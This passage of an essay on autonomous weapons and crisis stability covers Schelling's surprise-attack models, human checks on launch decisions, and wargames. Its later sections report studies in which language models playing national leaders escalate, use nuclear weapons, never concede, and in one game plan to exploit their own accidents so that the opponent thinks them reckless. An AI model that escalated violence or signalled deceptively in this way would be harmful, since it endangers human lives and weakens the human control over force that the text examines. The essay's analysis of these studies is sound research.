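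Records might be better evidence. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. Software would compute a short digital fingerprint of each record and send it to an international body when the attack happened. If somebody later questioned the attack, the state would hand over the full record, and the body could check that it matched the fingerprint it had received. The state could keep its tactics secret until then, but could not rewrite the record without changing the fingerprint.

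This would make it harder to invent an approval later, though a state could fake one at the time or fail to report the attack. It would also show only that somebody gave approval. If the reports about Lavender are accurate, a complete set of records would show a person approving every target after twenty seconds. An inspector could at least see how long each approval took, which nobody outside the Israeli military can see now.

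Even this much openness is unlikely for nuclear weapons. No government will let a rival examine the system that carries its launch orders, because knowing how it works could help the rival disable it. So neither Biden nor Xi could have confirmed the other's promise by inspection.

Countries may not always need to verify that a rival has kept its human check. In the one-off game, if accidents do enough harm, each country does better by keeping its own check whatever its rival does. Accidental nuclear launches probably do enough harm, because a government that lets a machine make launch decisions is in danger from that machine's mistakes. Mistaken return fire by uncrewed warships may do less harm, so each side might keep its check only if it trusted the other to do the same. If neither could see whether a person or a machine was deciding for the other side, that could be enough to make both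 automate.

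## What removing human checks does to crisis stability

A government that cannot tell whether a person or a machine controls its rival's weapons may attack first, which is more dangerous than automating its own. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could still frighten each other into war. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition) opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both want the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling ended one such chain of reasoning with "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must".

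When he worked the problem out, he found that the fear did not grow step by step in this way. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering a surprise attack −0.5, and a simultaneous attack zero. He also gave each side some chance of attacking irrationally or by accident, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. If both chances are below one-half, two rational players hold fire, and their fear of each other adds nothing to the danger. If either is above one-half, both attack at once. A small change in these chances can therefore decide whether both sides attack when they are near one-half, but has little effect otherwise.

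### When striking first looks better

A simpler model shows what moves the tipping point. A leader in a crisis thinks the rival will attack with probability *q*. Striking first costs *F*, whatever the rival was planning. If the leader waits and the rival attacks, the cost is *S*, and if the rival never attacks, waiting costs nothing. Waiting therefore costs *qS* on average, so striking first looks better when

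*q* > *F*/*S*.

With invented values of *F* = 60 and *S* = 100, the threshold is 0.6. If the rival then deploys faster weapons that could destroy more of the leader's aircraft before takeoff, *S* might rise to 150, which would lower the threshold to 0.4. A leader who puts the probability of an attack at 0.5 would wait in the first case and strike in the second, even though the rival is no more hostile.

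The June 1967 war fits this pattern fairly well. Egypt had massed troops near Israel's border, and each side's air force could destroy much of the other's on the ground. Israel struck first and destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft within hours. Historians still dispute whether Egypt was about to attack.

Such wars are rare, however. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, cite an article by Dan Reiter subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen". Reiter found only three since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the war of 1967. One reason may be that *F* is usually large. A government that attacks first takes the blame and may lose its allies, and if the victim's nuclear weapons survive, the attacker may suffer nearly as much as if it had waited.

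The formula also leaves out most of what leaders do in a crisis. They can move their forces, telephone the rival or make an offer, and waiting may bring better information. The formula treats *q* as fixed, although each side's preparations change the other's estimate. It reduces deaths, territory and blame to a single number, which no leader could calculate.

### Acting on more false alarms

An alarm can push *q* over the threshold. Suppose that in a severe crisis a leader thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of an attack that day. The warning system would certainly detect an attack, but it has a one-in-twenty chance of raising a false alarm if there is none. If the alarm sounds, *q* rises to about 0.51.

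The table shows the average loss from each choice after the alarm. The last row assumes that a check always gives the right answer early enough for the leader to respond before the missiles land.

| Choice | Average cost if *S* = 100 | Average cost if *S* = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Strike at once | 60 | 60 |
| Wait without learning more | 51 | 77 |
| Check, then strike only if the attack is real | 31 | 31 |

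Checking is the best choice in both columns. If there is no time to check, a leader facing the higher cost will strike at once, and in almost half of such cases the target will not have attacked. In the earlier false-alarm model, a shorter decision window leaves more alarms unresolved, so leaders face this choice more often.

Real checks are less reliable than the one in the table, but even a poor check is useful if it catches some false alarms and still leaves time to respond.

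### Less time to back down

Schelling imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The threat works only if the speed is dangerous but not immediately fatal, because the hitchhiker needs time to understand and comply, and the driver needs time to slow down. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver could not use speed as a threat.

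Governments similarly threaten each other with alerts or blockades, which raise the risk of war somewhat while leaving the other side time to give in. Automated forces may shorten that time, or react to a move that nobody meant as a threat.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Officers in Cuba had given the order without Moscow's permission, though Washington did not know this. Four days earlier, President Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if a U-2 was shot down, American aircraft would attack the missile site responsible. Kennedy held off, and the next day Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles. A machine programmed with that plan would have attacked. Nobody knows whether the attack would have led to a wider war, but it would have killed Soviet soldiers while the two governments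 were close to a settlement.

Fast weapons can also make signals harder to read. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, considers hypersonic glide weapons, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course. If Chinese radar detected an American one, Beijing might not know whether it was heading for China, what it would hit there, or whether it carried a nuclear warhead. If Washington fired a single non-nuclear missile as a warning, China might take it for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

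Speed may also change decisions made well before a crisis. In a talk summarised by NTI's *Risky Business*, Michael Horowitz warned that fighting at machine speed can bring quicker defeat as well as quicker victory. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that countries may fear losing a conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then turn to launch on warning or pre-delegation. He also gives the main objection, that war plans already allow for sudden defeat and a country can lose a battle quickly and still have its nuclear deterrent. This is less reassuring if nuclear and conventional forces share radars and communications, because an attack on those systems then harms both.

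### Allowing for the other side's machines

In Schelling's model, the chance of an irrational attack includes the chance that somebody launches the attacking force by mistake. If the rival has automated weapons, it also includes the chance that those weapons attack in error. Suppose a leader sees a 0.3 chance of a deliberate attack and, if none comes, a 0.15 chance that the rival's machines will attack by accident during the crisis. The combined probability is 0.405, just over the 0.4 threshold. The rival can make the same calculation, see that the leader now has a reason to strike, and conclude that it should strike first.

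Schelling also described how the danger can grow gradually. A warning system can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for an aeroplane, and for a given amount of spending, reducing one error usually increases the other. A government that fears an attack therefore demands less evidence before it retaliates. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival good reason to demand less evidence too.

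The outcome depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each side starts with a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake and adds *k* percentage points for every point of danger it sees in the other. If *k* is 0.5, both settle at 4 per cent. If *k* is 0.9, they settle at 20 per cent, and if it is 1 or more, the danger keeps rising until one of them attacks. Schelling's condition for a stable result is that the product of the two sides' reactions must be less than one, much like the condition for the return-fire rules discussed earlier. An officer who asks for better evidence in a crisis helps keep *k* low.

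Both sides would be safer if they agreed to demand more evidence before acting. But neither can see how long the other will wait to be sure, because that depends on the other's instructions rather than its radars.

Swarms are large groups of drones that coordinate with each other. The Pentagon demonstrated one with 103 small drones in October 2016. Altmann and Sauer describe what might happen if two hostile swarms were close together in a crisis. Each side's software would have a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and a drone that waited might be lost before it could fire. The software could mistake a glint of sunlight or an unexpected turn for an attack and start shooting.

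Some machines could make *q* smaller. If everyone knew that a country's weapons could fire only after it had been hit, its rival would have no reason to fear a surprise attack from it. But proving this would be as hard as proving that a human makes the decision to fire.

### The case for automatic retaliation

Threatening to retaliate after a nuclear attack is strange because by the time a government has to carry out the threat, millions of its people are dead, and killing millions more will not bring them back. An attacker might hope that the surviving leaders would hold back, or that none would survive, but automatic retaliation would go ahead in either case.

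In the model, this raises the attacker's *F*. If *S* is 150 and *F* rises from 60 to 90, the threshold rises from 0.4 back to 0.6. If *F* rises above 150, striking first looks worse than waiting, even to an attacker certain of being attacked. As Perimeter's defenders argued, automatic retaliation also gives its owner less reason to act on a doubtful warning. Horowitz and colleagues add that a state might automate its launch procedures, or threaten to, in the hope of a coercive advantage.

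Schelling even saw a use for the risk of accidents. If Soviet leaders noticed that every crisis made an accidental war more likely, they would have a reason to start fewer crises. It is much easier to believe that a government might lose control of a minor dispute than that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over one. By this reasoning, adversaries would be more afraid to provoke a government that gives up some human control.

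A threat deters only people who know about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but could not deter an American attack.

The risk that automatic retaliation starts a war by mistake is a bigger problem. Suppose the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack is one in a thousand each year, and automatic retaliation cuts it to one in five thousand. The system then prevents one attack every 1,250 years on average. If it starts a war by mistake more often than that, the country is less safe with it. No government could establish the rate of such mistakes from experience, because a system that caused a war once a century on average would still have about a 60 per cent chance of running for fifty years without one. Schelling made the same point about crises, that surviving one does not show it was safe.

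He also calculated how high the risk of an accident can be before a threat stops being worthwhile. If an accident would harm the threatener *Y* times as much as the other side's compliance would benefit it, the chance of an accident must be below 1/(1 + *Y*). For example, if war would be a thousand times worse than giving way in a dispute, that chance must be below about one in a thousand. This is a strong argument against using automated launch as a bargaining tool, since few disputes are worth even a small risk of nuclear war.

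The argument for automatic retaliation also applies only to machines that wait for nuclear explosions before launching. The risk of an accident is much larger with a machine that launches on warning, because it can destroy another country in response to a faulty chip or sunlight on clouds.

### Whether better warning gives leaders more time

Better sensors are easier to justify because they can help leaders without making decisions for them. Scharre and Horowitz both argue that software could give leaders more time by recognising a launch sooner. Horowitz and colleagues think automation could also get a launch order through damaged communications. A president who trusted such a system would have less reason to order a launch early for fear of losing communications.

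In the earlier false-alarm model, lengthening the window from four minutes to six cuts unresolved alarms from about 1.4 a year to 0.5. But if the new system raised three times as many false alarms, about 1.5 a year would go unresolved, slightly more than with the four-minute window.

Developers have no recordings of a large nuclear attack to train such software on, so they have to use simulations. An enemy might also hack the software or feed it false signals. Even with an earlier warning, a government may lack information it needs. Johnson calls better Chinese sensors a mixed blessing, because they might make China more confident that its forces would survive, or just give it longer to worry about what an approaching missile was carrying.

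Horowitz expects people's trust in a new system to pass through three stages. At first they trust it too much and are prone to automation bias. After some disappointments they trust it too little, even as it improves, and might disregard a correct finding that an alarm was false. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. He notes that a little distrust might help protect against automation bias in missile warning.

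The last stage may be hard to reach in nuclear warning. Over thousands of flights, a pilot learns how far to trust an autopilot, but a warning officer sees only uneventful shifts, exercises and false alarms, none of which shows whether the software would detect a real attack.

Accurate warning systems on the rival's side also help, because they make the rival less likely to attack by mistake. Schelling compared two suspicious rivals to business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. The United States did something similar at the end of 1999, when officials worried that the date change would confuse Russia's warning computers. Russian and American officers watched American missile-warning data together at a base in Colorado over the new year.

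### How much risk governments would accept

Altmann and Sauer, Johnson, and Horowitz and colleagues all think fighting at machine speed could lead to unintended escalation. They also agree that a government becomes more dangerous when it fears for its second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons it would use to retaliate. Johnson writes that the less secure a country thinks these forces are, the more willing it will be to use autonomous systems in its nuclear arsenal. Horowitz and colleagues had reached nearly the same conclusion a few months earlier.

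Analysts disagree more about how much restraint governments will show. Altmann and Sauer expect an arms race, because the parts are cheap and software is easy to copy or steal. They also think swarms will tempt governments to attack first, since swarms are hard to defend against and put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk. Their claim about escalation applies only to rivals that both have such weapons.

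Horowitz was more cautious in 2026, arguing that many of the gloomier predictions assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. He says generals want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control over nuclear use. He adds that armed forces have barely begun to bring AI into their nuclear systems, so neither side has good evidence. The lack of evidence is a fair criticism of Altmann and Sauer, whose argument relies on technical reasoning and comparisons with stock markets and online booksellers. But it also means that nobody has shown governments to be as careful as Horowitz expects.

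The disagreement is clearest over submarines and mobile missile launchers, which a country can use to retaliate because an enemy has trouble finding them. Altmann and Sauer worry that drones will make them easier to find, as does Johnson. Horowitz replies that an attacker would have to find every launcher at about the same time and hit each one before it moved, and that underwater drones lack the power and communications to follow submarines reliably. Johnson reports similar doubts about submarines, but he thinks the fear alone could be enough to destabilize a crisis. Even if the United States programmed underwater drones to threaten only submarines without nuclear missiles, Chinese commanders might still worry about their small fleet of missile submarines.

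Both may be right, because Horowitz mostly describes what would hold an attacker back, while Johnson describes what would frighten a defender. An American admiral may know that the drones keep losing their targets, but a Chinese admiral has to guess, because the Americans will not publish their failed tests.

Horowitz expects countries that are confident in their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI than countries that fear losing theirs. He thinks North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted. Dictators may also want automation because it would reduce the number of officers who could disobey a launch order. The Soviet decision to build Perimeter fits his theory. The theory also implies that if the United States gets better at finding other countries' nuclear weapons, it may push them towards riskier launch systems aimed at Americans.

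Altmann and Sauer propose a ban on autonomous weapons, while Horowitz suggests an agreement to keep people in control of nuclear launches. Either would need a rival's consent. Horowitz admits that the countries least confident in their ability to retaliate, which he expects to take the most risks, may also be the least willing to sign.

### Forces that can afford to wait

A government can make waiting safer on its own by building forces that survive a first strike. In the model, this lowers its *S*. If *S* falls from 150 to 80 while *F* stays at 60, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.75, and if *S* falls below 60, striking first never looks better. It also raises the rival's *F*, because more missiles would survive the rival's first strike and could be used to retaliate. Survivable forces on one side, such as submarines, can therefore make both sides less likely to attack first.

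Britain keeps at least one submarine with nuclear missiles at sea at all times. A safe on board holds a sealed letter from the prime minister, with instructions for the commander if an attack has destroyed the government. An enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the leaders in London, even though retaliation is not automated. The commander can also take hours or days to find out why contact with London has been lost. This arrangement has much of the deterrent value of automatic retaliation and gives far more opportunity to correct a mistake, though an attacker might hope that the letter told the commander not to fire.

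Schelling saw that disarmament can weaken deterrence, because a smaller force may have too few missiles left after an attack. Suppose a government thinks it needs ten surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the government's missiles. If each side has forty missiles, about twenty would survive an attack by all forty, but if a treaty limits each side to fifteen, only seven or eight would. The smaller forces could do less damage in a war but might make one more likely. Both sides could accept the lower limit more safely if their missiles were harder to find or destroy.

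Missile submarines are expensive, and a poorer country may be unable to keep one at sea all the time. Rivals will also keep looking for them, so a force that is safe today may not be safe in twenty years. Nor does having such a force make leaders wait before launching. The United States has had missile submarines at sea since 1960, but a president might still launch its land-based missiles on warning to avoid losing them.

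Survivable nuclear forces don't help a ship's captain who has ninety seconds to judge an approaching missile, but a navy can apply the same idea on a smaller scale by keeping its crewed ships out of range and sending uncrewed ones ahead. If the uncrewed ships hold fire and the alarm turns out to be real, the navy loses equipment, but its commanders still have time to decide what to do next.

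## What wargames and simulations show about escalation

No two automated forces have fought a war, so researchers have used games to study what such a war might look like. These games bear on three questions that commentators often merge: whether a machine chooses more violence than a person would, whether people mistake a machine's actions for deliberate decisions by the government that owns it, and whether fast interaction causes escalation by itself, whoever is deciding. A game can help answer one of these questions without helping to answer the others.

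### A blockade by one ship

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a single wargame in which human players acted out a conflict between China and a US-led alliance, in a future where every side had AI and autonomous weapons. RAND judged escalation from the events of the game rather than on a numerical scale.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, gives a move-by-move account of the wargame. China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the blockade, and it failed. China then began a submarine campaign and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft, and the allies sank a Chinese submarine with its crew. China answered with a missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew with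 damage and casualties.

Yuna Wong, who led the study, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. She says it was "a different game" after the first deaths.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems in its wargame led to inadvertent escalation. The game is weak evidence for this, because a blockade and a submarine campaign take days or weeks, and because the side that relied more on people to make decisions chose to sink the crewed submarine. The game is better evidence that people can misread a machine. The Americans could not work out what the one-ship blockade meant, and an attack on uncrewed aircraft, which may have looked low-risk, helped cause the first deaths.

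RAND also compared different mixes of people and machines, and judged escalation less likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting. The American and Japanese forces roughly fit this description. China had the opposite mix, with AI making many decisions and crews at risk. But China also began the game by declaring that it would impose its will on the region, so its aims may explain its aggression just as well as its mix of people and machines does. The allies' caution also had a drawback, because it left China to decide when to escalate.

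Players used the degree of autonomy as a signal. During an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands, the allies set their ships' missile defences to work fully autonomously, and China only watched. RAND also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. If so, a navy that sends uncrewed ships ahead to give its commanders time may also make those ships more tempting to attack.

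Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against reusing combat games to study deterrence or escalation control, because political questions need different information from military ones. A designer can look up a missile's range, but not how many deaths a particular leader would accept before backing down.

### Language models as governments

Later researchers replaced the human players with language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run a fictional country for fourteen simulated days. They tested five models in scenarios that began peacefully, with an invasion or with a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times. Every day the models chose from a list of actions that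 ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences.

Rivera and colleagues gave each action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation, often in patterns that were hard to predict, and on rare occasions they used nuclear weapons. The scale affects how severe the escalation appears, since seven acts of posturing add up to the same score as one act of violence. Nobody ran the same simulation with human players, so the experiment cannot show that people would have escalated less.

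Max Lamparth and colleagues compared people with OpenAI's models in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a two-move crisis between the United States and China in which an AI weapon, set to fire automatically, misfires. They then asked the models to simulate the teams. People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

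The simulated teams' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked a model to write out the players' discussion or simply to state what the team would do. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, although it surely would in a real team. The simulated players also barely responded to each other in discussion. That is a serious omission for studying human checks, which often consist of one person telling the others that they are wrong.

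The models in both studies are now obsolete, so their results are mainly of historical interest. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University in Virginia, describes a later exercise that had the opposite result. It compared a human version of the US National Security Council with an AI version in a crisis over Taiwan. The people repeatedly escalated and signaled that they would confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. Yet China invaded only in the game against the AI. Restraint by one government does not necessarily reduce violence, though a single exercise cannot rule out chance or a bolder set of Chinese players as the explanation.

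### Payne's nuclear crises

The most detailed simulation is in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games across seven scenarios, for a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. Each then chose an action, which could differ from its announcement, without seeing the other's choice.

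The models chose from thirty options. Payne had given each option a value, hidden from the models, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with zero for a return to the starting positions. He reports that 95 per cent of games included tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes rather than an attack on cities. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

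The 95 per cent figure may be too high. Payne treats values of 450 and above as tactical use, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats against cities. A game could therefore be counted as nuclear use even if no nuclear weapon was detonated. He notes that models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with deadlines. The median of its highest moves was 900 in those games, compared with 175, which stands for moving nuclear weapons forward, in games without deadlines. But the scenarios with deadlines were also the most desperate. One briefing told the model that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that failure to act first meant "certain destruction". Another said that defeat would end the nation's independence and that "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the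 effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. A person who believed the first briefing might attack too, since it already settles the question that theories of first strike leave to the leader.

The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more violent option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded while its opponent advanced would have lost ground, which may explain the lack of concessions that Payne finds puzzling. But the scoring can't fully explain the escalation. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in a dispute watched by worried allies, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in forty turns. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within sixteen.

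Payne built accidents into the game as well. Any nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming a move one to three steps more violent, and only the side that made it knew this was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. That figure mostly reflects the settings, because at 10 per cent a move, twenty moves give an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times after an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

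A real order would pass through several people, any of whom might question it. The leaders in Payne's game had no staff to consult and nobody who could refuse an order, so the game cannot show how many of the accidents such checks would have stopped.

The simulation also does not test machine speed. A deadline of fifteen turns limits how many moves are left, but not how long a model can take over each one. Without human players in the same scenarios, the results cannot show whether people would have been less violent. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes a different aim, which was to find out why the models decided as they did.

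### Prompts, goals and referees

A few months later, two defence analysts, League and Dawson (2026), ran a similar game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* and at first got a much calmer result. AI players controlled two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute, set their own goals, and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear war.

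This suggests that the objective matters more than the model's character or its arsenal. League and Dawson are cautious about this conclusion because they ran each version only a few times. They also changed both the goals and the menu of options from Payne's design, and do not know which change mattered.

A rival explanation is that models learn from a large literature on nuclear threats and a much smaller one on backing down. Panda and Reddie (2026) favour this view in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They also object that games between language models provide data about the models, not about the people who would decide in a war. This is a strong objection to using Payne's results to predict what presidents will do. It is weaker if a president's advisers rely on such a model, because the model's tendencies then become part of the advice.

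*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier study's wargame substantially reduced escalation by language models. Models can therefore be made less prone to escalate, but this also means that no single figure describes how prone a model is. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that Payne did not use the companies' strongest models, and newer versions have since appeared.

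The referee can also cause escalation. In a free-form game, the referee decides what each move achieves, and increasingly the referee is another language model. If one model writes that its blockade has paralysed the enemy's economy, and the referee accepts this as fact, the crisis gets worse because of how the move was worded. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls this escalation through adjudication and lists it among five ways such games fail. He thinks that no such game should inform policy without an auditable case for its safety, and that for now these games should be used to expose weaknesses in AI agents that might influence decisions. Payne's fixed scoring avoids the adjudication problem but builds the designer's assumptions into the result.

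### How people read a machine

The models' behaviour matters less if a human rival discounts it because it comes from a machine. In survey experiments that Payne summarises, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found that people may take a nuclear threat more seriously when an automated system backs it, as the case for automatic retaliation assumes. But respondents were judging a hypothetical threat, and did not face an approaching missile that might have been launched by mistake.

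*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, comes closer to a real experiment. In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis games with experienced players and randomly varied what they knew about their rival's use of AI. Random assignment makes it much easier to attribute a difference in play to that knowledge rather than to differences between the players. The games did not vary whether a person could stop the machine, but a similar game could.

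### Testing the human check

Suppose two teams of naval officers command opposing warships from separate rooms, in real time. Each ship has the same software, which tracks approaching drones and fires at any that look hostile. The drones, some attacking and some harmless, take three minutes to arrive, and every pair of teams faces the same sequence. The organisers randomly assign each pair to one of four versions of the exercise.

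| | No pause | One-minute pause |
|---|---|---|
| **No veto** | The software fires at once | The software fires after a minute if the drone still looks hostile |
| **Veto** | The software fires unless the team stops it within three seconds | The software fires after a minute unless the team stops it |

Everything else stays the same, including the briefing, the sensors and the senior officer each team can phone. The organisers count shots at harmless drones, rounds of return fire and real attacks that get through. They include the last count because a team that vetoed everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

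If both versions with a pause do equally well, the benefit comes from slowing the exchange, and the officers add nothing. Automation bias could cause this, if teams let the software fire whatever it proposes. If the veto helps only when there is a pause, the officers' judgement is useful but needs time. If return fire lasts longer without a pause, with the same software and drones, that would be direct evidence that speed causes escalation. None of the earlier games provides such evidence.

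The main obstacle is the number of games needed. Suppose a harmless drone leads to an exchange of fire in 60 per cent of games without the check and 40 per cent with it. By the usual statistical standards, the organisers would need about 95 games of each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the check cut the figure to 20 per cent, about 20 of each would be enough. RAND played one game. League and Dawson think that controlling for everything that varies between human players would take more games than even a well-funded programme could run.

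AI players could make the games cheaper, for example by rehearsing the scenario thousands of times to check whether it is too easy. They could not replace the officers, because the experiment is about what people do when they have a veto and a minute to decide whether to use it.

Officers in a game also know that nobody will die. League and Dawson note that games make players more willing to act than they would be in reality, so the teams might fire too often. But this would affect all four versions, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than the number of mistaken shots in any one.
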